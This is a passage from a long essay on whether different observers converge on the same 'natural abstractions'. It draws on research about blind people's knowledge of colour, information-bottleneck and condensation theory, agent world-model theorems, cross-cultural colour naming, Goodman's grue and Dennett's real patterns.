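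He regards the sequence as a natural latent over the individual trees. Someone who knows the sequence and some general background learns little about one tree by examining another, which satisfies mediation. They could also work out the sequence from a moderate number of trees, which satisfies redundancy. Although the sequence is hidden inside cells, it counts as information relevant far away because common ancestors passed down copies of it to trees in different places.

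Wentworth distinguishes knowing that a latent exists from knowing its value. Someone may understand that pressure, volume and temperature connect a gas's present state with its later state without having measured any of them. Two observers with different instruments may therefore have the same abstraction in this sense, even if one of them cannot determine its value.

The reply is limited because the sequence is redundant only for an observer who can examine DNA. Several different three-letter groups in DNA code for the same component of a protein, so some changes to the sequence make no visible difference to the tree. Looking at more trees from the outside will never reveal these changes. An outside observer can work out the tree's species, which is coarser information. Biologists could infer that inheritance had a hidden carrier from its visible effects, but they needed new instruments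 to learn the details.

Even a species can be hard to recognise from too few measurements. The whitebark pine grows as a low, sprawling shrub on exposed mountainsides and as an upright tree in milder places, and a few other species also grow as shrubs in harsh conditions. An observer who recorded only overall shape would group some whitebark pines with the wrong species. An observer who recorded more features would need the concept of a species to explain what the shrubs and the upright trees have in common. The extra data would lead this observer towards the biologist's category, as Wentworth would expect.

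### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth offer a real test of what happens when an observer lacks a sensor. The philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make such a person understand colour. He imagined a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and takes "yellow" to mean their texture.

Research on verbs of seeing gives little support to Locke. Blind and sighted adults both treat staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and both distinguish a flash from a glow. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, the two groups' judgements of how similar such words are were virtually indistinguishable. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared brain activity in 21 blind and 22 sighted people as they processed verbs for light, sound and actions of the hand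 and mouth. In a region that responds strongly to verbs, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly for any of these categories.

Knowledge of what particular things look like is less uniform. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, the blind participants and the sighted laboratory group sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put the same two animals in one pile. They also measured how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles, on a scale where a higher score means that a feature is easier to put into words:

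| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, though they should have agreed most about it if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

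The blind participants' mistakes fit the explanation that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only non-bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind group correctly said sharks have scales, but most of the sighted group said sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

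Redundancy could explain these results. Many facts about a bird, such as its song, its eggs and its ability to fly, indicate what kind of animal it is, and knowing the kind lets an observer predict feathers and wings. An observer who lacks one sense can therefore still infer the category from other evidence. Colour is different, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common. Touch could instead explain part of the pattern, since blind people can feel shapes and textures but not colours. Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule this out.

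In a later, closer study of colour, Kim, Bedny and others asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults for the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and manufactured ones, such as cars, and then how likely two examples of the same thing were to be the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that natural things of one kind have more consistent colours than manufactured ones. The two groups also made similar judgements about objects they had never heard of. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

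Blind people cannot observe colours, so this understanding must come largely from sighted people. Barratt, in a summary for the British Psychological Society, calls the source almost certainly linguistic. There is also evidence that blind people rely more on language in general. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* found that when a word had many close neighbours in meaning, as measured from large collections of text, this sped up recognition more for blind people than for sighted people.

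Language does not transmit everything equally well, though. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. *Embodied language of emotions* compared how people with different degrees of sight connect emotions with parts of the body. The groups' answers correlated with each other at 0.79 or more. A model built from simple statistics about which words occur together correlated with those answers at only 0.29 for sighted people and 0.38 for people blind from birth, so it explained about 8% and 14% of the variation. Better language models might explain more. Blind people also feel emotions in their own bodies, so shared experience probably accounts for some of the agreement between the groups.

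The studies are therefore good evidence that people can learn much of a category's structure without the sense that originally gave rise to it, but weak evidence that they would use the category by default, because sighted people had already chosen which distinctions to name. A community of blind people who had never met anyone sighted would be a fairer test. They could learn about birds from their songs and feathers, and about sunlight from its warmth, but they might have no reason to suspect that swans and polar bears shared a colour until someone built an instrument to measure light.

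## Goals and questions

Two observers with the same sensors can sort the world differently if they have different goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game. The board is a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. Each round starts from a random board and lasts a million steps, which is more than enough time to set every pixel.

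Two players, A and B, are identical except for their scoring rules:

- A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half.
- B gets a point for every black pixel in the inner square of four by four and every white pixel on the rim.

Either player could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. But if their programs have to be short, they do better to group pixels that need the same treatment. The essay predicts that A will then form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", that B will form "inner square" and "rim", and that neither will form the other's categories.

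These two distinctions share zero bits of information. The inner square has 16 pixels, 8 of them in the top half, and the rim has 20, 10 of them in the top half. Someone who learns that a randomly chosen pixel is in the top half therefore still gives it a 44% chance of being in the inner square. Default use fails completely here, although the players have the same sensors, data, speed and computing power.

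The board is an unusual world, however, because its starting colours are random and independent. No part of it carries any information about any other part, so the natural latent over any two parts is empty, and all of a player's abstractions have to come from the player's goal. If every row always started in a single colour, both players could remember a starting board in 6 bits instead of 36, and both would have a reason to think in rows, whatever their scoring rules.

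The presence of other agents can also make a distinction worth learning. One reader of the essay imagined A and B playing on the same board. They want the same colour for 18 of the pixels and opposite colours for the other 18. B would keep reversing A's work on those 18, and A could not predict which ones without distinguishing the inner square from the rim.

### The best summary for a query

A query is the question that an observer wants its summary to answer. In 1999 the physicists and computer scientists Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek worked out how the best summary depends on the query, in *The Information Bottleneck Method*. Let X be everything the observer could record, Y the answer to the query and S the summary. The best S is the one that minimises

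I(X; S) − β I(S; Y).

β sets how many bits of storage one bit about Y is worth, as in Gordon and colleagues' work on magnets. Y was the distant environment there, but it can be anything. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the words, the best summary discards most of what distinguishes one voice from another. If Y is the speaker's identity, the best summary keeps the voice and can discard most of the words.

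In the pixel game, let X be the location of a random pixel and Y the colour that the player wants there. With β set to 2, the formula gives these results, where lower is better:

| Summary of the location | Bits stored | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top or bottom half | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Inner square or rim | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Both distinctions | 1.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
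| Exact pixel | 5.17 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Each player does best with its own distinction, and the other player's is worse than storing nothing.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them for good results, face the same choice when they group the states of an environment. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered the possible groupings by what they must preserve. The strictest groups two states only if every action has the same rewards and consequences in both. Looser ones preserve only how valuable each action is in the long run, and the loosest preserves only which action is best. When A has to decide whether to flip a pixel or move on, the loosest summary is a single bit recording whether the pixel has the wrong colour. A needs to know which half the pixel is in to work out this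 bit, but the bit gives no information about the half because the colours start out random. So even with a single goal, which summary to keep depends on what the summary is for.

A world model is an internal description that an AI system uses to predict its surroundings. *Physical AI* (2026) treats the compression in such a model as relative to the task. It therefore asks designers of AI systems for the physical world to state how much error they will tolerate, how far ahead the model must predict and which queries it must answer.

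This is consistent with the claim that natural abstractions exist, because once somebody has fixed X, Y and β, the best summary is a matter of fact that B could calculate for A. But the claim that observers use these abstractions by default now requires them to have similar queries.

### Concepts that serve many questions

Real agents have many questions, and a concept that helps with several of them is more useful than one that helps with only one. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat built a theory of concepts called condensation on this idea in a 2025 paper. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025), a review of the theory, compares it to an information desk. The clerks know in advance every question visitors may ask, and they keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with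 a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, for example. Suppose each subject needs 100 pages of its own and the equations need another 50. The desk could organise them in three ways:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 250 | 250 |
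| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 150 | 300 |
| A third notebook for the equations | 150 | 250 |

The third notebook is at least as good as the alternatives for every possible visitor, so choosing it does not require knowing which questions are most common. Similarly, in the best case of Eisenstat's theory, an agent's concepts depend on which questions it might face, not on how often it faces each one. The main way goals could affect concepts remains, because goals can still determine which questions the agent might face. For example, a desk that had to answer only A's and B's questions about the pixel board would have two notebooks and nothing to put in a shared one.

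Eisenstat proved that if two agents each organise the same variables almost as efficiently as possible, their concepts approximately correspond. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains. But Demski recommends reading the variables as questions that interest the agent, since dividing experience into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. On that reading, the right answer is relative to a list of questions, and the theorem shows that agents with the same list will agree.

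The theorem is more general than the corresponding result about natural latents. Gillen and Chiang (2026) showed in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that any natural latent can serve as the shared notebook in a simple condensation, so the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Condensation also allows layers of latents. In their example, 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters, which form two groups. One latent describes the centre of a group and applies to many points, another describes the centre of a cluster and applies to fewer, and each point has its own remaining noise. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones can fit these data well, but it scores badly because somebody who asks about a few of the later points has to retrieve information about all the earlier ones.

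Demski also notes that some sets of variables have no efficient condensation, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Its results also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, which Demski finds hard to justify except by the results. If visitors asked only one question at a time and storage space didn't matter, each question could have its own notebook, and shared concepts would be unnecessary.

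### Goals that arrive late

When Soto asked Wentworth why dependence on goals did not worry him, Wentworth answered that some goals force an agent to track far more than it needs at the moment. He compared having such a goal to playing a board game whose winning condition is revealed only near the end. Until then, a good player gathers resources and information and builds tools that would help with almost any winning condition.

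He had given a mathematical version in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The original theorem, by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, has the impressive title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Wentworth pointed out that it shows much less. By its definition, a device that simply copies its input to its output counts as a model. His improved version, which he calls the Gooder Regulator Theorem, describes an agent that works in stages:

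1. The agent receives data X about a system whose state is Z.
2. It stores a memory M of the data and loses the rest.
3. It receives a second message, which determines the game it has to play.
4. It acts, using M and the second message.

The agent plays as well as possible and keeps storage to a minimum, so M contains only the information needed to play that well. Wentworth also assumes that whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about Z, the best action differs between them in at least one game. By the theorem, M must then be equivalent to P(Z | X), the agent's beliefs about the system given its data.

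The proof has two halves. If two sets of data lead to the same beliefs, the same strategy is best for both, so an agent would waste storage by remembering which set it had seen. If they lead to different beliefs, some game requires the agent to act differently, so it has to remember the difference.

In the pixel game, suppose a player sees the location of a pixel, must store a summary of it, and only then learns whether A's rule or B's applies. The player now has to keep both distinctions, which sort the pixels into groups of 8, 8, 10 and 10. This takes about 1.99 bits instead of one, still far fewer than the 5.17 bits needed for the exact location. Two players in this position would use the same four groups, even if one later played for A's points and the other for B's.

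### What competent agents must know

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a related result by asking what a capable agent's behaviour reveals about its knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anybody who can give an agent enough different goals and watch what it does can reconstruct a model of its environment. They assumed the following:

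- The environment has a finite number of states, the probabilities of moving between them never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, and never chooses at random.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

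Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. The reconstructed probability then differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot has a worn switch that turns on a lamp with unknown probability. Somebody asks the robot to press it 100 times and to choose whether the lamp must come on at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot chooses the more likely one, so as r rises from 0 to 100, its choice will change from "more than r" to "at most r". If it changes at about 70, the switch works about 70% of the time, and we can learn this from the robot's behaviour without looking inside it.

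An agent with n = 201 and δ = 0.1 must estimate the probability of an event to within about 0.05 if that probability is one half. If the probability is 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.003, so the agent need not know that the event can happen at all. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may have no model of these probabilities, because its choices need not reveal anything about them.

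Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model was still low and shrank in proportion to 1/√n. They stress that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

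Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see which state they are in. The second extension depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, which means an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, if every state looks the same to an agent, its best choices do not depend on the true probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from its behaviour.

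### The limit of the reply

These theorems give agents with many goals less reason to discard the same facts than to know the same facts, and an abstraction has to discard something. Richens and colleagues start from a given list of states and show that the agent must know how likely each transition between them is. On the pixel board, this list would contain every arrangement of colours with every position of the cursor, about 2.5 trillion states. Two agents that know all the transition probabilities have the same model of the board, but may group its pixels differently.

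The pixel game shows that it doesn't take many goals to leave a player with no information to discard. There are 2³⁶ scoring rules, or about 69 billion, that assign a target colour to each pixel. For any two pixels, some of these rules assign different colours, so a player who might face any of the rules has to store the exact location. Six well-chosen rules are enough to tell all 36 pixels apart. If the rules are picked at random, each has an even chance of separating any given pair of pixels, so after 15 rules there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 630 pairs remain together.

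A player can discard more information when the range of goals is restricted. If every rule assigns the same colour to a whole row, there are 64 possible rules, and a player can prepare for all of them by storing the row and forgetting the column. This halves the storage, from 5.17 bits to 2.58. The reply to the objection therefore needs some limit on the goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches a similar position with a different argument. It proves that agents which do well on average across a family of prediction tasks must preserve in memory the distinctions those tasks make, so a different family may require a different memory.

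The world itself can limit what an agent needs to store. If Z in Wentworth's theorem is the state of a gas an hour from now, an agent prepared for every game about it would still store only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, because collisions scramble the rest. Nothing destroys the details on the board, so an agent prepared for every game there has to store them all.

Most everyday objects are somewhere in between, and for these the argument depends on which goals agents have. Wentworth holds that a natural abstraction is information relevant to many things in many places, so it is likely to matter to any particular goal. This is convincing for the location of an energy source, since agents with almost any long-term goal need energy. It is less convincing for the difference between an oak and a maple, which is irrelevant to many goals.

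*Abstractions are not Natural* also reports a suggestion by Alex Altair, an alignment researcher, for making the restriction precise. Perhaps small differences between goals cause only small differences between abstractions, and only an enormous difference in goals produces a completely different set. The board example partly supports this. If A's rule changes for a single pixel, the old and new groupings still share 0.84 bits out of one. But B's rule, which shares no information with A's, is just as short to describe and differs from it for only 18 pixels, so a goal need not be strange or complicated to require different abstractions.

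### Whether needs select from a discrete set

In Wentworth's example of how needs select a subset of the natural abstractions, a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator never encounters snow and so never uses the abstraction "snow". He calls the whole set approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. The islanders may lack the concept of snow, but they will not have a slightly different one. People elsewhere may divide snow into several finer kinds, each of which would again be a separate, unambiguous concept.

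If the set of natural abstractions is discrete, dependence on goals would not threaten the hypothesis, because goals would only affect which members of the set an agent uses. Two agents with different goals may use different members, but whenever their concepts roughly match, they match exactly. A teacher could then point out a new concept with a few examples, because the learner would have no very similar concepts to confuse it with. Discreteness also makes the hypothesis easier to test, since it predicts that nobody will find agents whose concepts vary smoothly from one to the next.

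Snow is a favourable example because water freezes at a definite temperature, whereas "warm" has no such boundary. Temperature may be a single natural abstraction, but anyone dividing it into warm and cool has to choose a cut-off, and there is no physical reason to prefer 20 degrees to 21. Any agent that can store only a few categories has to make choices like this, and its goals will influence where it draws the line.

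Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives the mathematical example of a random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal probability. An observer can summarise a long walk by recording its position at a point near the middle, then at a point within each half, and so on. A second observer can do the same with different points. In a walk of 1000 steps, one observer might make the first record at step 500 and the other at step 520. The walk is typically about 22 units from its start by then, but the two recorded positions typically differ by only 4 or 5 units. Nothing about the walk makes either step a better choice.

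Eisenstat expects that a few records from one set will be enough to work out any record in the other approximately, but he does not expect the two sets to match one to one. If he is right, translation between observers is still possible without discreteness, although a learner would need more than a few examples to discover exactly which points the other observer had chosen.

### How tree experts sort trees

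Experts in different occupations provide a test with real people because they deal with the same things for different purposes. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch and colleagues (1997) recruited three kinds of tree expert from the Chicago area: taxonomists, who study how trees are related; landscape workers, who choose and plant them; and maintenance workers, who look after the trees in parks. Each expert sorted cards with the names of 48 kinds of tree into groups.

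The taxonomists and the maintenance workers both sorted mainly by biological kind, but they weighted physical features differently. The landscape workers sorted largely by use, with groups such as ornamental trees, street trees and "weed trees". The objection predicts this, because landscape workers have to decide what to plant where, and how closely two trees are related matters little to that decision.

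In a second task, the researchers told the experts about an unfamiliar property of one tree and asked which other trees were likely to share it. The taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with the groups they had sorted the trees into. The landscape workers instead relied more on botanical relationships, especially genus, the level of categories such as oak and maple. They evidently knew the biological categories all along, so their goals affected which categories they used for sorting but not which ones they knew.

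This fits Wentworth's picture, in which observers share a set of abstractions and their needs determine which ones they use. It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because all the experts grew up among people who already used words like "oak". They also weren't randomly assigned to their occupations, so differences in training may explain some of the differences in sorting.

A later study suggests that shared goals do not guarantee shared categories either. *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* (Medin et al., 2006) compared Native American and majority-culture fishing experts who lived in the same part of Wisconsin and fished in much the same ways. The majority-culture experts tended to sort fish by biological kind or by their value to anglers, while the Native American experts more often grouped fish that live in the same places. Further experiments indicated that the two groups knew much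 the same facts but organised them differently, and differed in how easily each kind of fact came to mind. Culture, as well as occupation, can therefore affect which categories people use first.

### Why languages name colours as they do

Colour words are another good test, since colours vary continuously and a language has to divide them into a few categories. Some languages have only about three main colour words, while English has eleven. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages, mostly from small, non-industrial societies, named 330 coloured chips.

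Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to these data, with English added, in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018). Here X is the colour a speaker has in mind, S is the word, and Y is what the listener needs to work out about the colour. The researchers found that the languages came close to the best possible trade-off between a simple vocabulary and accurate communication. Much of the variation between languages was explained by a single number, β, which sets the weight given to accuracy relative to simplicity.

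As β rises in the model, new colour categories appear at distinct thresholds, as new features did in the magnets that Gordon and colleagues studied. The categories are therefore discrete in number, but the boundaries between them are soft, both in the model and in real languages, and speakers name large regions of colour inconsistently.

Calculating the trade-off requires knowing how often people need to talk about each colour. In 2017 Edward Gibson and colleagues argued that languages name warm colours more precisely than cool ones because the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured. Zaslavsky and colleagues re-examined this in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) and found that the way human eyes and brains represent colour could by itself explain this difference in precision. But perception could not explain all of colour naming, and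 the remainder showed signs of communicative need.

In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Colin Twomey, Gareth Roberts and colleagues (2021) estimated these needs from the vocabularies of 130 languages. Speakers needed to refer to some regions of colour about 30 times as much as others. The most needed regions matched the colours of important objects, including the ripe fruits that primates eat. Needs also differed between languages, and speakers' location and local environment explained part of the difference. Because the researchers inferred the needs from colour words, the match with fruit is a valuable but partial independent check on the estimates.

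Newer work follows individual languages as they change. Zaslavsky, Karee Garvin and colleagues (2022) compared recordings of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Ivory Coast, made about forty years apart. They reported that its colour categories had changed considerably but stayed close to the best possible trade-off, which would have been unlikely if the categories had drifted at random. Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2023) studied the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The 71 participants who spoke only Tsimane' used two of its words interchangeably for green and blue. The 30 who had also learned Spanish carried over its distinction between *verde* and *azul*, using one of the Tsimane' words for green and the other for blue.

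Colour naming supports both sides of the argument about goals. People with different needs divide colours differently, but the differences are moderate, and one simple trade-off accounts for many of them. However, nearly everyone in these studies has the same three kinds of colour receptor, and everyone has some reason to recognise ripe fruit. The agreement between languages is therefore good evidence that observers with similar eyes and broadly similar needs will develop similar categories, but weak evidence about observers whose eyes and needs are both different.

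## Whether the world favours some descriptions over others

People who name colours alike have similar eyes and needs, so any summary raises the question of whether people use it because the world favours it or because of what people are like. Soto took this question furthest, in an essay about why learning works. A computer that has seen part of a data set can predict the rest only if the data follow some regularity. Two points determine a straight line and eleven determine a curve of degree ten, but no number of points makes the rest of a random data set predictable. The variables that people track, such as pressure, happen to follow unusually simple laws.

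Soto's explanation starts from the observer. People are large-scale patterns themselves, so a universe without such patterns would contain nobody to ask the question. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A macrostate is worth tracking only if it helps an observer to predict or control other macrostates that it already tracks or cares about. Pressure matters to people because it varies with temperature and can kill them.
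2. Nothing in the microstates alone determines which macrostates an observer should start from.
3. An observer is itself a macrostate that persists over time, so it will notice the patterns that have a bearing on its own survival.
4. A universe that looks like noise to us might therefore be full of patterns, and even of observers, built from macrostates that we can't recognise.

The first three steps support the conclusion that what is worth tracking is relative to a starting set. The fourth needs the stronger claim that any starting set would do, or at least that a great many would. The first three steps don't establish this. Similarly, which towns are nearby depends on where a traveller starts, but some starting points may have no towns nearby.

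The particle in two wells shows the gap, because knowing which well it is in now still helps predict which well it will be in ten steps later, while the diagonal description does not predict its own later value. This test uses only the macrostate being tested, so it avoids Soto's circle. One reader similarly noted that Soto had already restricted the starting sets a good deal by describing observers as patterns that persist.

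Soto also doubts that usefulness can single out a starting set. If somebody calls a macrostate natural because it helps with many others, Soto answers that for any macrostate one can construct just as many others that it helps with. This counting argument works only if one ignores the laws of motion. It is right for the particle's four states at a single moment. There are seven ways to sort four states into two groups, of which three are pairings and four set one state apart from the rest. Each pairing gives information about five of the seven, itself and the four that set one state apart. But ten steps later, knowing which well the particle was in still gives information about five of the seven, while knowing its earlier position or diagonal gives practically none about any of them.

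### A scrambled universe

Persistence alone, however, is a weak test. Suppose a universe has a million states, and its law leads through all of them in no apparent order and then back to the first. The first half-million states on this loop can be called "day" and the rest "night". Day lasts half a million steps, so even this universe has a very persistent macrostate. But an observer who comes across a state generally can't tell whether it belongs to day or night without running the law forward until the next change. That takes 250,000 steps on average, so the macrostate saves no work.

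Soto's own example is a simulation of our universe with all the positions shuffled. A viewer would find it extremely hard to recognise molecules, or even to notice that causes act locally. On a shuffled Game of Life board of 2000 by 2000 cells, a glider would be a handful of flickering cells far apart. But the shuffle doesn't change the causal connections. The next value of each cell still depends on only nine cells, and an experimenter can find out which nine by flipping cells one at a time. Once the experimenter has done this for every cell, they can reconstruct the original board.

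The pattern is also there for a viewer who can only watch, though it is harder to find. Writing down the shuffle takes about 82 million bits. The board has 4 million cells, so a few dozen steps of raw data take up more space than the shuffle, the starting board and the rules together.

In a universe where pure chance sets every new state, no fixed way of sorting the states would help predict later ones. A table with a separate entry for every moment could still match the successive states to an observer's life, but everything about that life would come from the table.

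Soto resisted excluding such tables because any limit on how complicated a decoding may be seems arbitrary. But instead of setting a fixed limit, one can compare the length of the decoding with the length of the data. Millhouse (2021) defends a related standard, on which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program is enough to interpret it that way. By this comparison, Soto is right about a universe scrambled with a fixed key, which may hide its patterns as thoroughly as encryption hides a message. However, the comparison does not support the idea that every random-looking universe is full of hidden patterns.

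### What arbitrary groupings cost

Another reader replied that physics limits what observers can be made of. An observer's parts must affect one another, and no influence travels faster than light. A mind made of particles scattered between the Earth and the Sun could need more than eight minutes to connect one perception with another. Information also degrades over distance, so a large computation needs something like wires to connect its parts. These limits, together with the locality of causes, rule out most scattered patterns as observers.

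The same reader argued that arbitrary categories take more precision and more information to use. If the visible spectrum runs from 400 to 800 nanometres and "red" means everything above 600, an instrument that is typically off by 5 nanometres will misjudge whether light is red about 1% of the time. If a colour is instead defined as 200 wavelengths picked at random, such as 402, 505 and 780, the same instrument will be wrong about 40% of the time, even if its user has the complete list. Its errors would have to shrink to about 0.2 nanometres to get back to 1%. The list itself takes nearly 400 bits, whereas red can be defined with one number.

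The reader added that erasing bits takes energy. By Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This part of the reply is weak, because the extra precision amounts to four or five bits per reading, and the minimum energy needed to erase them is about a thirtieth of the energy in one photon of green light. The effort of building a precise instrument and learning the list is a much better reason to avoid the scattered colour.

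Perhaps another observer would experience wavelengths of 505 and 780 nanometres as neighbours. The reader saw no particular reason to expect this, and there is some reason to doubt it. A prism spreads wavelengths out in order, whoever is watching. Most pigments absorb a broad band of neighbouring wavelengths, so a light sensor made of ordinary materials will tend to group them together.

In answer to a similar reply, Soto did not deny that the territory shapes the maps that observers make of it, or that all good maps may turn out to agree about certain features. But Soto held that this agreement needs a separate argument based on the details of our world, because one can conceive of a world that leads observers to make two very different kinds of map with no translation between them. A simple example would be a world with two kinds of matter that do not interact, where observers made of each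 kind could know nothing of the other.

This demand is fair, and the argument from limited resources only partly meets it. There are about 10¹²⁰ ways to pick a set of wavelengths from 400, and only about 80,000 of those sets are unbroken bands. Limited resources rule out almost all the other sets, but they still leave many candidates for "red".

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the best-known version of this problem in 1955. He defined the word "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If t is still in the future, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support two predictions, that emeralds first examined after t will be green and that they will be blue.

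We can't rule out "grue" because its definition mentions a time, since which words need a time in their definitions depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse, blue for things examined before t and green for the rest. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. In the example of the two rooms, observer two's quantity T xor a had the same symmetry with the state of the lamps.

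Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. If that is the whole explanation, people agree about emeralds because they share a history of use, and an observer with a different history might rightly prefer "grue".

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, examine a later answer by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. He represents concepts as regions of a space in which similar things lie close together. A natural concept has to be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green passes this test, but grue fails it in a space that includes time, because its region jumps from green to blue at t. Gärdenfors himself asked whether people could pick a space that makes their favourite properties come out natural, which is the same question Soto raises about starting sets. Scholz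 and Vosgerau conclude that the test identifies concepts that are economical for a mind. For them, a natural concept is one that interaction with the world reveals.

Green and grue differ in what a device needs to detect them. A photocell behind a green filter responds to green things without a clock. A device that sorted things into grue and not grue, and kept doing so after t, would need a clock and a record of what people had already examined. A speaker of the grue language can describe the photocell in unfamiliar terms, but still needs the extra parts to build the second device. As with the lamps, the physical arrangement is asymmetrical even though the probabilities are symmetrical.

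### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test that does not depend on what people find similar. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating black and white bars, with random errors. Copying the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A�shorter description might state the bar pattern briefly and then list the errors. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the list takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730, and at 50% there is no saving, so the pattern has vanished.

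Dennett expected creatures with other senses or interests to perceive patterns that people miss, and held that those patterns would have been there all along. He also thought that observers could reasonably choose different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones sees only a pattern of bars in a set of dots and gets a third of the dots wrong, while Brown finds a complicated order in the errors and gets only 5% wrong. Listing the exceptions takes Jones about 826 bits and Brown about 258, so Brown's description is shorter unless his pattern takes more than 568 bits more to write down than the bars do. Jones may still prefer the bars because they are easier to calculate with and still beat chance, so both he and Brown can get rich betting on the next dot.

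Dennett went further in the case of beliefs. Two people might use different accounts of a woman's beliefs to predict what she will do, disagree in some important cases, and still be equally successful over the years. Dennett thought there might then be no deeper fact about which account was correct. He still thought some descriptions were better than others. Astrologers also describe elaborate patterns, he observed, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

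McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that if any pattern is real, all patterns are. Anyone can write a set of measurements as the sum of any pattern they choose and a remainder. Oceanographers do this with the height of the sea, attributing a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator to the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys of up to 150 metres to uneven gravity, and a difference of 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal to local causes. McAllister holds that the world causes the measurements as a whole, so each component must have some group of causes, including components nobody has yet thought to pick out.

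The oceanographers' example is good evidence that one set of data can contain several real patterns. But the general argument fails because not every term in a sum needs a cause. A height of 5 metres equals 1000 metres plus −995 metres, but nothing raised the water by 1000 metres. McAllister also objects that any limit on how noisy a real pattern may be is a convention. That is true of a limit such as 10%, but a pattern that predicts no better than chance is useless to everybody, whatever limit they choose.

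### Scales and kinds

James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened Dennett's test in 2007. As McAllister quotes them, a pattern is real only if it supports predictions that no physically possible device could get from another real pattern that takes less computation to unpack. They combine this with the idea that what exists is relative to scale. According to *Structural Realism and Effective Ontology*, they call the combination "Rainforest Realism" because it accepts a great variety of things as real.

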